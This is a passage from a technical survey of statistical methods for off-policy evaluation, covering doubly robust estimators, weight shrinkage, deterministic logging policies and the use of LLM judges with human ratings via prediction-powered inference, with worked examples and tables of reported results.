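Jiang and Li tested the method on standard control problems. In Mountain Car, where a program must drive an underpowered car up a hill within 100 steps, the doubly robust estimator was more accurate than weighting for all four target policies, as long as the data were split suitably between fitting the model and computing the estimate. It usually beat weighting even when q̂ was a constant guess. In a sailing problem, weighting with normalised weights matched the doubly robust estimator for two of the four policies.

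They found that confidence bounds with guaranteed coverage were usually too wide to use, and relied instead on the normal approximation, whose coverage they did not report. The approximation is doubtful when a few sequences carry most of the weight. If the log contains none of those sequences, the standard error will also be far too small.

### Fitting the reward model to reduce variance

With recorded probabilities, the reward model affects only the variance, so an analyst can choose the model that makes the variance smallest. Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation*, worked out how to do this. For a new policy that takes one action in each context, their method fits the model to logged cases that match the new policy's action by minimising

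Σ ((1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ²) (Yᵢ − μ̂(Xᵢ, Aᵢ))².

The weights follow from the third variance term, which multiplies an error at X by (1 − π)/π. Cases where the logged action matches the new policy's make up only a share π of the log at X, so this factor is divided by π again, giving weights of (1 − π)/π². The usual weights for fitting the model to the new policy's actions are 1/π.

The prompts from the earlier sections show the effect, if the evaluator knows the rating probabilities of 0.8 for easy prompts and 0.2 for hard ones. The new weights are 0.31 and 20, compared with 1.25 and 5 for the usual fit. Suppose the model can predict only one number for all prompts:

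| Fitting weights | Prediction | Standard error of the doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.82 | 0.0304 |
| 1/π | 0.70 | 0.0284 |
| (1 − π)/π² | 0.52 | 0.0272 |
| None needed (correct model) | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.0269 |

The third model is badly wrong about easy prompts, and its plug-in estimate would be 0.52 instead of 0.70. But it is accurate where ratings are scarce, so the doubly robust estimate is nearly as precise with this model as with the correct one. Changing the weights would not help a model flexible enough to fit both kinds of prompt.

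Farajtabar and colleagues used the same nine classification datasets. With a logging policy that chose labels at random, the root mean squared errors on four of them were:

| Dataset | Plug-in | Weighting | Doubly robust, usual fit | Doubly robust, minimum variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.438 | 0.087 | 0.060 | 0.055 |
| SatImage | 0.385 | 0.041 | 0.025 | 0.019 |
| PenDigits | 0.564 | 0.045 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
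| Letter | 0.471 | 0.047 | 0.036 | 0.032 |

The method also reduced the error in most of their sequential problems, but minimising the variance among unbiased estimators helps little when all of them are very noisy. In one problem known to favour the plug-in estimator, with 512 sequences, the error fell from 0.90 to 0.67, while the plug-in's error was 0.06.

### Shrinking the weights

The other approach accepts some bias. Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues (2020), in *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage*, replace each weight w with a smaller weight ŵ, which they derive by minimising upper bounds on the mean squared error. If the reward model is reasonably good, the problem reduces to minimising

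λE[(ŵ − w)²] + E[w²ŵ²], which gives ŵ = λw/(w² + λ).

With no assumption about the reward model, they minimise

2λE|ŵ − w| + E[ŵ²], which gives ŵ = min(w, λ).

The second solution is ordinary clipping, which analysts had long used without this justification. In both solutions, λ = 0 gives the plug-in estimator and a very large λ gives the ordinary doubly robust one. They differ in how they treat extreme weights. With λ = 16, the first turns a weight of 4 into 2 and a weight of 20 into 0.77, so the more extreme case counts for less, whereas clipping at 4 sets both weights to 4.

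Su and colleagues choose the reward model, the type of shrinkage and λ by minimising an estimate of squared bias plus variance. They tested this on nine classification datasets in 108 conditions, half of which had noisy rewards. The version they recommend had lower errors than existing methods in most conditions. A more cautious version, which added two standard errors to the estimated bias, did best without noise but much worse with it. In a separate test on ranked document lists, shrinkage reduced the mean squared error by a factor of at least 1.5. The best λ in hindsight would have reduced it much further, so choosing λ from the data is still a weak point.

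They also found that the minimum-variance reward model works poorly with shrinkage. Of five reward models, it was statistically among the best in only 18 of the 108 conditions, compared with 62 for a model fitted with weights of w². This may be because heavy shrinkage brings the estimate close to the plug-in, for which the minimum-variance model is a poor choice. Even without shrinkage, it did worse than the simpler least-squares fits, contrary to what Farajtabar and colleagues' results suggest. The two teams used different policies and sets of competing models, and neither study shows which result is more typical.

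### What shrinkage does to intervals

Recorded probabilities guarantee an unbiased estimate only if the estimator uses the true weights w, because the correction then cancels the plug-in estimate's error on average. Using shrunken weights ŵ instead introduces a bias of E[(ŵ − w)(Y − μ̂)], unless the reward model is right about the cases whose weights changed.

In the film and series example with the flat reward model, clipping the weight of 4 to 2 gives an estimate of 0.42 instead of 0.46. The table assumes normally distributed estimates:

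| Visits | Root mean squared error, full weights | Clipped weights | Coverage, full weights | Clipped weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.092 | 0.062 | 95% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 0.029 | 0.043 | 95% | 23% |
| 10,000 | 0.009 | 0.040 | 95% | 0% |

With 100 visits, clipping makes the estimate clearly more accurate, but the interval already contains the true value too rarely. With more data, a fixed limit is worse for both accuracy and coverage. Choosing λ from the data helps because the method of Su and colleagues shrinks less as the variance falls. But the method is designed for low mean squared error, which allows a bias about as large as the standard error, and Su and colleagues did not report coverage.

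An analyst could widen the interval by a bound on the bias. The bound that assumes nothing about the reward model is E|ŵ − w|, which is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 here, ten times the actual bias and too large to be useful. For a confidence interval, full weights are better if overlap is good enough to make them usable. Shrunken weights make more sense for picking the most promising of several policies for a live test.

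### Too many actions

A platform with thousands of items can log only a few choices of each. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes the bias that results when the logging policy covers a small fraction of the actions. It also finds that, for learning a new policy rather than evaluating one, optimisation becomes a bigger obstacle than errors in estimating value.

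Choosing items uniformly at random guarantees that the log covers everything. Douglas and colleagues prove that this minimises the worst-case error of the weighting estimator if the platform knows nothing about the policy it will later evaluate. The error can still be very high, and users see many items they do not want. Once the platform has some information about rewards, uniform choice is no longer the best design.

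Another option is to compute the weights for groups of similar actions. Suppose the old policy chose evenly among 1,000 films, 100 in each of ten genres, and the new policy always picks one particular film. The ordinary weight is 1,000 for that film and 0 for the rest. The weight for its genre is only 10, and it applies to all 100 films in the genre. Weighting by genre is unbiased if genre alone determines the reward, which is seldom true. Shimizu and Forastiere (2023), in *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces*, add a reward model that can also use the film itself, so the estimate is unbiased if either the grouping assumption or the reward model is right. If both are wrong, the bias depends on how much the model's errors differ between films of the same genre. They tested the combined method only in simulations, where it had less bias than group weights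 alone and much less variance than the standard estimator.

### Logging policies that never vary

Many commercial systems always take the action with the highest score. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) points out that the highest bidder in an online advertising auction wins with probability one, so the log contains no information about how any other advertisement would have done in that auction. Recorded probabilities are useless here because they are all 0 or 1. *DOLCE* (2025) notes that the bias can then be irreducible, and that trimming usually just changes the target population. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses logs from other domains, such as other countries or hospitals. This works only if what people respond to is similar enough across domains.

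Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, use a different source of randomness for ranked lists, which is users' clicks. Customers click on different products even if a shop always shows the same list. The method weights each purchase by the probability of a click on that product under the new policy, divided by the probability under the old one. In their example, a product in last place gets a click 20% of the time, and the new policy would raise that to 48%, so its purchases get a weight of 0.48/0.20 = 2.4.

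The method requires that every product with a chance of a click under the new policy also had one under the old policy. It also assumes that what a customer spends after clicking does not depend on the rest of the list. The doubly robust version adds a reward model, but this reduces only the variance. If the estimated click probabilities are wrong, a better reward model does not change the bias, so the estimator is not doubly robust in the usual sense.

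In simulations with a fixed logging policy, click weights had much lower error than existing methods, even when spending depended on the rest of the list. Those simulations used six products and lists of six, so users saw every product. In a test on data from the video app Kuaishou, with ten videos and lists of six, click weights still did best, but noticeable bias remained, as expected if the logging policy never showed some of the videos.

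### Policies built on language models

A language model is also a policy, with the prompt as the context and the response as the action. There are so many possible responses that two models rarely produce the same one. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), so the ratios multiply as they do in a long sequence of decisions. If the new model gives each token of a 200-token response a probability 5% lower than the old model did, the weight is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. When nearly all weights are that small, the correction is close to zero and the doubly robust estimate is practically the plug-in estimate. Occasionally a large weight appears and dominates the estimate.

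*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) avoids these ratios by comparing the meanings of responses. It converts each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. It then weights the old model's human-rated responses so that together they resemble the new model's unrated responses as closely as possible. In its basic form, the method matches each new response to the most similar old one, and an old response's weight is its share of the matches. The weights multiply the errors of a reward model made up of small language models acting as judges.

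They tested the method on human preferences between chatbot answers, with ten repetitions of each setting. The target was how often people preferred the new model's answers to those of its competitors. The table gives the mean absolute errors:

| New model or source | Doubly robust, estimated ratios | Similarity weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.088 | 0.049 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.065 | 0.010 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.125 | 0.103 |
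| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers | 0.129 | 0.071 |

The advantage depends partly on the embedding. With simple word counts instead of a neural embedding, the doubly robust error for GPT-4 fell from 0.088 to 0.023, compared with 0.013 for similarity weights. With a majority vote of the judges as the reward model, the doubly robust estimator was slightly better for GPT-4. The theory also requires the judges' errors to be similar for similar responses, and its error bound shrinks slowly. If the embeddings vary in five independent directions, the bound shrinks no faster than n^(−1/5), which is too slow for an ordinary confidence interval. Xiang and colleagues report errors but not coverage.

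Logs from deployed language models often lack known probabilities. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) had to estimate the probabilities with which a health coach chose its tools and style. The estimates for tools had an average calibration error of 0.157, large enough to distort the weights, and the log contained only 23 sessions. The study evaluated each turn separately and made no claim about a policy's value over a whole conversation. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) explains that when users choose the model themselves, the same characteristics can influence both their choice and how they judge the model's answers. This violates the missing-at-random assumption unless X includes those characteristics, and the paper uses randomised data to address this problem.

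For language-model agents that take many steps, *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a model of the environment on logged sequences and simulates the new agent in it. This avoids multiplying ratios across steps, but it is a plug-in method with no weighted correction, so nothing corrects the estimate for errors in the simulated environment.

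Developers can run a new language model on old prompts, which is an advantage over most other policies. A hospital, for example, cannot try a new treatment policy on past patients. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that generating responses is cheap but grading them is expensive. It also warns that even with a large effective sample size, the old model's responses may not cover the kinds of response the new model tends to give. A developer who can afford even a few hundred new grades can avoid this coverage problem by generating responses from the new model and having people grade a random sample of them.

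## Evaluating generative AI with human ratings and model judges

Developers often grade a language model's answers with another language model, called a judge, because human ratings are slow and expensive. In a typical evaluation, every answer has a judge's score, and a small share also have a human rating. Here Y is the human rating, and X includes the judge's score, written f(X).

### Prediction-powered inference

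Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, averages the judge's scores and then corrects for the judge's average error on the answers that people rated. With N answers, of which people rate a random m, the estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(Xᵢ) + (1/m) Σ_rated (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)).

This is the doubly robust estimator with the judge as the outcome model and a constant propensity of m/N. Substituting both into the AIPW formula gives

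(1/N) Σ [ f(Xᵢ) + (Rᵢ/(m/N)) (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)) ].

In the correction, 1/N times N/m equals 1/m, and Rᵢ is zero for unrated answers, so the estimator reduces to the PPI formula. Some versions average the judge's scores over only the unrated answers, which makes little difference when people rate a small share of the answers.

Since the evaluator picks the rated answers at random, a bad judge adds no bias and affects only the variance:

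Var(θ̂) = (1/N) [ Var(Y) + ((N − m)/m) Var(Y − f(X)) ].

In the running example, the system succeeds on 0.9 of easy prompts and 0.5 of hard ones. Suppose people now rate a random 200 of the 1,000 answers, and each judge gives one score to all answers to easy prompts and another to all answers to hard ones. The last column uses the best possible recalibration of the judge's scores:

| Judge's scores (easy, hard) | Judge's average | Average correction | Standard error, PPI | Standard error, recalibrated |
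|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | – | – | 0.032 | – |
| 0.9, 0.5 (correct) | 0.70 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 1.0, 0.6 (lenient) | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 0.99, 0.01 (overconfident) | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.035 | 0.030 |
| 0.5, 0.9 (reversed) | 0.70 | 0 | 0.039 | 0.030 |
| 0.8, 0.8 (uninformative) | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

The PPI estimate averages 0.70 in every row. The lenient judge makes the same error on every answer, so the correction removes it without widening the interval. The overconfident judge's errors vary from answer to answer, so the correction depends more on which answers people happened to rate, and the interval is wider than it would be without a judge.

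### Tuning and recalibrating the judge

PPI++ adds a number λ that controls how much the judge counts:

θ̂ = (average human rating) + λ × (judge's average on unrated answers − judge's average on rated answers).

With λ = 0 the judge has no influence. The value that minimises the variance is

λ* = (share of answers unrated) × Cov(Y, f)/Var(f),

which the evaluator estimates from the data. For the overconfident judge, λ* is 0.8 × 0.4/0.98 = 0.33, and the standard error falls from 0.035 to 0.030. For the reversed judge, λ* is negative. Estimating λ adds a little noise in small samples, but in large ones PPI++ is never less precise than the human ratings alone.

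*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI++ with the best λ is efficient when both the judge and the raters give pass-or-fail verdicts. With finer scales, a single multiplier may not be enough for efficiency. RePPI (recalibrated PPI) replaces the judge's score with a flexible estimate of the average human rating at that score.

In one of their simulations, the judge sorts answers correctly into categories 1, 2 and 3, but the true average scores in those categories are 1, 2 and a value that ranges from 3 to 9. When the third average is 9, the unexplained variance is 9 if the judge's raw scores are used as predictions, 3 if the best straight line is fitted to them, and 1 if each category gets its own average. Every corrected method kept its coverage, and the flexible ones had the narrowest intervals.

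### Coverage with real judges

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes. They treated a random 10% as known, hid the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. The intervals had a nominal level of 90%:

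| Method | Coverage | Interval width |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's average, uncorrected | from 0% to nearly 100% | – |
| PPI | slightly above 90% | 0.35–0.44 |
| PPI++ | close to 90% | 0.27–0.30 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 0.76–0.96 |

The Rogan–Gladen method comes from medical testing. It estimates how often the judge passes good answers (sensitivity) and fails bad ones (specificity), then solves for the true success rate:

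θ̂ = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The denominator, known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. In these data it ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, and dividing by such small numbers magnifies the noise.

The results support the coverage of PPI++, but these judges seem to have added no precision. With 41 to 49 votes and a win rate near one half, an ordinary 90% interval from the human votes alone would be about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, which is slightly narrower than the PPI++ intervals.

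### How many human reviews an evaluation needs

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* turns the variance formula into a planning tool for its two-stage design. Let n* be the number of ratings that an all-human study would need, σ² the variance of the ratings, and ρ² the share of that variance that the judge's score explains. With a rating probability of π = m/N, the two designs are equally precise when

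σ²/n* = (1/N) [ σ² + ((1 − π)/π) σ²(1 − ρ²) ].

Solving for the number of human ratings gives

m = N(1 − ρ²)/(N/n* − ρ²).

Suppose an all-human study would need 200 ratings, the judge scores 2,000 answers, and ρ² is 0.70. Then m = 2,000 × 0.30/(10 − 0.70) = 64.5, so 65 human ratings are enough. The same formula gives these requirements for other judges:

| ρ² | Ratings needed, N = 400 | Ratings needed, N = 2,000 | Minimum for any N |
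|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.07 | 193 | 188 | 186 |
| 0.22 | 176 | 160 | 156 |
| 0.40 | 150 | 125 | 120 |
| 0.70 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.90 | 37 | 22 | 20 |

However many answers the model judges score, the evaluation still needs at least n*(1 − ρ²) human ratings. The judges in the Chatbot Arena test had a ρ² of roughly 0.02 to 0.22, so they would save at most about 22% of the human ratings.

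The evaluator has to guess ρ² from a pilot study. If the pilot estimate is 0.70 but the true value is 0.40, the 65 ratings are only as informative as 106 ratings in an all-human study. The study's final estimate is still unbiased, but its interval is 37% wider than planned.

The relevant ρ² also depends on the question. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared GPT-5's scores with reference scores for answers to 5,000 Arena prompts. The overall correlation was 0.47 (ρ² of about 0.22), but much of the agreement was about which prompts received good answers from every system. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27 (ρ² of about 0.07). Comparing two systems on the same prompts involves subtracting one rating from the other, which cancels differences between prompts, so the smaller ρ² is probably the better guide for planning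 that comparison.

If the judge is more reliable on some kinds of answer than on others, people should rate more of the kinds it judges less reliably. With 500 answers of each of two kinds and ρ² values of 0.8 and 0.3, *Augmenting Human Evaluation* finds that 33 human ratings of the first kind and 61 of the second match an all-human study of 200. Using the same rating probability for both kinds would take about 102 ratings instead of 94. When the probabilities differ, the estimator must use the known probability for each kind instead of m/N. Some platforms choose the next human comparison based on earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) combines such comparisons with a judge's predictions to rank models.

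### Reusing ratings from another system

To save money, an evaluator may measure the judge's errors on system A's answers and apply the correction to system B. Suppose the judge passes 80% of both systems' correct answers, 30% of A's wrong answers and 50% of B's, because B's mistakes are more persuasive. A is right 60% of the time and B 55%, but the judge passes 60% of A's answers and 66.5% of B's. The judge's average error on A is zero, so PPI with A's ratings leaves B's estimate at 0.665. Rogan–Gladen with A's error rates gives B (0.665 − 0.3)/0.5 = 0.73. Both methods rank the worse system first. Selecting A's answers for rating at random does not fix this, because every answer from B still has a rating probability of zero.

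*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this reversal in real data, comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key. On the biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a Youden's index of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. A Rogan–Gladen comparison that used shared error rates for both models gave a clearly negative difference, although the true difference was positive. In simulations, PPI++ with ratings of each system's own answers stayed close to its nominal coverage.

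*Causal Judge Evaluation* uses answers from one base system to fit a curve that converts the judge's scores into expected reference scores. It then applies the curve to other systems, but requires a check for each one. The evaluator collects perhaps 50 to 200 reference scores for the new system and tests whether the curve's average error is zero.

The benchmark used 4,961 Arena prompts, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge and GPT-5 in place of human raters. The curve passed the test for a second run of the base model, a larger model and a model with a different prompt. It failed for a system designed to be unhelpful, overestimating its quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. A curve can pass the test and still be wrong for some kinds of answer, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average.

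The study also shows how the choice of interval affects coverage. The 95% intervals below come from three methods. One treats the fitted curve as known, another adds the uncertainty from fitting it, and the bootstrap refits the curve on each resample and also adds the doubly robust correction:

| Prompts | Share with reference scores | Curve treated as known | Fitting uncertainty added | Bootstrap with correction |
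|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5% | 21% | 85% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 21% | 75% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 35% | 83% | 95% |
| 2,500 | 5% | 15% | 70% | 97% |

With 1,000 prompts and 50 reference scores, uncertainty about the curve made up about 90% of the variance. An interval that ignores this uncertainty is less than a third as wide as it should be. These figures exclude the unhelpful system, and they measure coverage of GPT-5's average score, not of a human average.

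### When raters choose what to rate

A constant propensity is wrong if raters pick their own answers. In the original running example, they rated 400 easy prompts and 100 hard ones, and the plain average was 0.82. PPI treats those 500 ratings as a random sample:

| Judge's scores (easy, hard) | PPI estimate | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5 (correct) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1.0, 0.6 (lenient) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
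| 0.99, 0.01 (overconfident) | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 0.5, 0.9 (reversed) | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 0.8, 0.8 (uninformative) | 0.82 | 0.82 |

When the evaluator chose the answers at random, the overconfident judge only widened the interval. Now it causes a larger error than having no judge, because it scores hard prompts far too low and the raters skipped most of the answers that would have shown this. Recalibration works in four of the five rows because the outcome model only needs to know here whether a prompt is easy or hard, and the judge's score is enough to tell. Recalibration cannot help if the score leaves out something that affects both the rating and the decision to rate. Correct propensities of 0.8 and 0.2 would bring every row to 0.70.

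Neither remedy works if the selection depends on the rating itself. In a separate experiment on Arena preferences, *Causal Judge Evaluation* varied the share of wins in the sample used to fit the curve, while the true share stayed at about 51%. The estimate was 0.14 too low when that sample had 30% wins and 0.14 too high when it had 70%. Rogan–Gladen had almost no bias, because the judge's error rates on wins and losses don't depend on how common wins are.

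### Correcting for shift and dropout together

Guerdan and colleagues designed a doubly robust estimator for raters who drop out and for rated samples that differ from deployment. They have a source sample, in which some raters complete their ratings, and an unrated target sample from deployment. X describes the rater and the conversation. It also includes a persona rating, which a language model gives when told to answer as a person of a certain age, gender, race and education. With Nₜ target cases and Nₛ source cases, the estimate is

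θ̂ = (1/Nₜ) Σ_target μ̂(Xᵢ) + (1/Nₛ) Σ_source Rⱼ ŵ(Xⱼ) (Yⱼ − μ̂(Xⱼ)).

The weight w(X) is the frequency of cases with a given X in the target relative to the source, divided by the probability that the rater completes the rating. If a kind of case is twice as common in the target as in the source and raters complete half of those ratings, its weight is 2/0.5 = 4. Only the outcome model uses the persona rating, so a poor persona makes that model less accurate but does not by itself invalidate the estimate.

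The team compared two ways of estimating the weights. The classical version fits the relative frequency and the completion probability separately and divides one by the other. The direct version estimates the whole weight at once by minimising the Riesz loss. Both use five-fold cross-fitting.

They tested the estimators on three datasets:

- **Synthetic:** 2,500 source and 2,500 target cases with five yes-or-no features and known nuisance functions.
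- **PRISM:** 1,000 real conversations, rated for helpfulness from 1 to 100. The source conversations were about controversial topics, and the target ones had no set topic. GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings.
- **DICES:** 300 real conversations with 25 human safety ratings each, from 1 to 4. Source conversations contained one type of harm and target conversations several.

In the two datasets of real conversations, the make-up of the raters also changed, from that of the DICES rater pool to that of the American population. The share with a college degree, for example, fell from 65% to 38%. The team controlled the size of the shift by mixing target cases into the source sample. To simulate dropout on PRISM, they let GPT-5 indicate a preference to abstain. On DICES, they used the raters' reports of how well they had understood the task. They created most persona ratings by adding a chosen amount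 of bias and noise to the true ratings.

The table shows the average coverage and width of 95% intervals across all levels of shift, dropout and persona quality, with 40 trials per setting:

| Method | Synthetic: coverage | Width | PRISM: coverage | Width | DICES: coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human rating | 6% | 0.35 | 0% | 1.49 | 0% | 0.07 |
| Outcome model alone | 44% | 0.10 | 2% | 0.91 | 4% | 0.02 |
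| PPI++ | 3% | 0.17 | 0% | 1.01 | 1% | 0.03 |
| RePPI | 56% | 0.19 | 66% | 1.36 | 40% | 0.05 |
| Doubly robust, separate weights | 85% | 0.21 | 82% | 1.75 | 32% | 0.06 |
| Doubly robust, direct weights | 100% | 0.28 | 93% | 1.68 | 86% | 0.09 |

PPI++ and RePPI assume that the rated cases are a random sample, so their low coverage is unsurprising. Of the two doubly robust versions, the one with direct weights had higher coverage on PRISM than the one with separately fitted weights, even though its intervals were slightly narrower, because its estimates were closer to the truth. On DICES, the version with separately fitted weights did worse than RePPI, which uses no such weights, evidently because dividing one uncertain estimate by another can add more error than it removes.

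Coverage of 100% on the synthetic data means that the intervals were too wide. The average error there was about 0.03. If the errors were roughly normal, an interval about 0.15 wide, around half the actual width, would have been enough for 95% coverage. On DICES, the intervals missed the true average 14% of the time instead of 5%. With 40 trials, the coverage in any single setting is uncertain by several percentage points, so the averages across settings are more informative than the individual results.

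### Text embeddings and nuisance learners

Nuisance models need numerical inputs, so Guerdan and colleagues converted each prompt and response into an embedding and compressed it to 15 dimensions. The results were stable with 12 or more dimensions. If compression discards a detail that affects both the rating and dropout, the missing-at-random assumption fails. Such a failure may partly explain the lower coverage on DICES, where dropout depended on how well raters understood the task.

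A small neural network produced the direct weights. The appendix calls the outcome model a random forest, but the listed settings include a learning rate and trees only two or three levels deep. Random forests have no learning rate, so the model was probably boosted trees. The study did not compare forests, super learners and linear models, and it offers little guidance on choosing between them.

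According to the appendix, the team chose the smaller of two networks partly because it improved coverage. An evaluator with real data doesn't know the true average and so can't choose a network by its coverage, which means coverage in practice may be lower than in the table.

Coverage also improved with persona quality. With direct weights, coverage on PRISM and DICES was valid when the persona ratings had a correlation of at least 0.65 with the human ones. Real language models produced weaker personas for DICES, with correlations of 0.43 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-4o mini. With every model tested, the doubly robust intervals covered the truth much more often than RePPI's.

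### What no estimator repairs

All these methods assume that people in deployment would give the same ratings as the people in the sample, once X is taken into account. Suppose crowdworkers accept 80% of a system's medical answers, but the nurses who will use it would accept only 60%. With ratings from crowdworkers alone, every estimator approaches 0.80. Adding the rater's profession to X shows that the sample contains no nurses, but it cannot correct the estimate without data on how nurses rate. The evaluator has to collect some ratings from nurses.

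Human ratings can also mismeasure quality. Suppose raters approve 95% of a system's correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. If the system is right 70% of the time, its average rating approaches 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.755. A second system is right only 65% of the time but writes so persuasively that raters approve 60% of its wrong answers. Its average approaches 0.83, so it appears better. Collecting more ratings makes the evaluator more certain of this wrong ranking.

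A model judge can make this problem harder to notice. If the judge and the raters both favour long, confident answers, their scores will agree closely, so ρ² will be high and the interval will be narrow around the wrong value. Agreement between them is therefore not evidence that either measures quality.

The remedy is to measure a random subsample more accurately, for example by having experts check each claim against sources. The expert verdict becomes Y, and the ordinary human ratings join the judge's scores in X. The raters' mistakes then widen the interval instead of biasing the estimate. If the ratings and scores together explained 70% of the variance in the expert verdicts, expert verdicts on 65 of 2,000 answers would give as precise an estimate as 200 expert verdicts alone.
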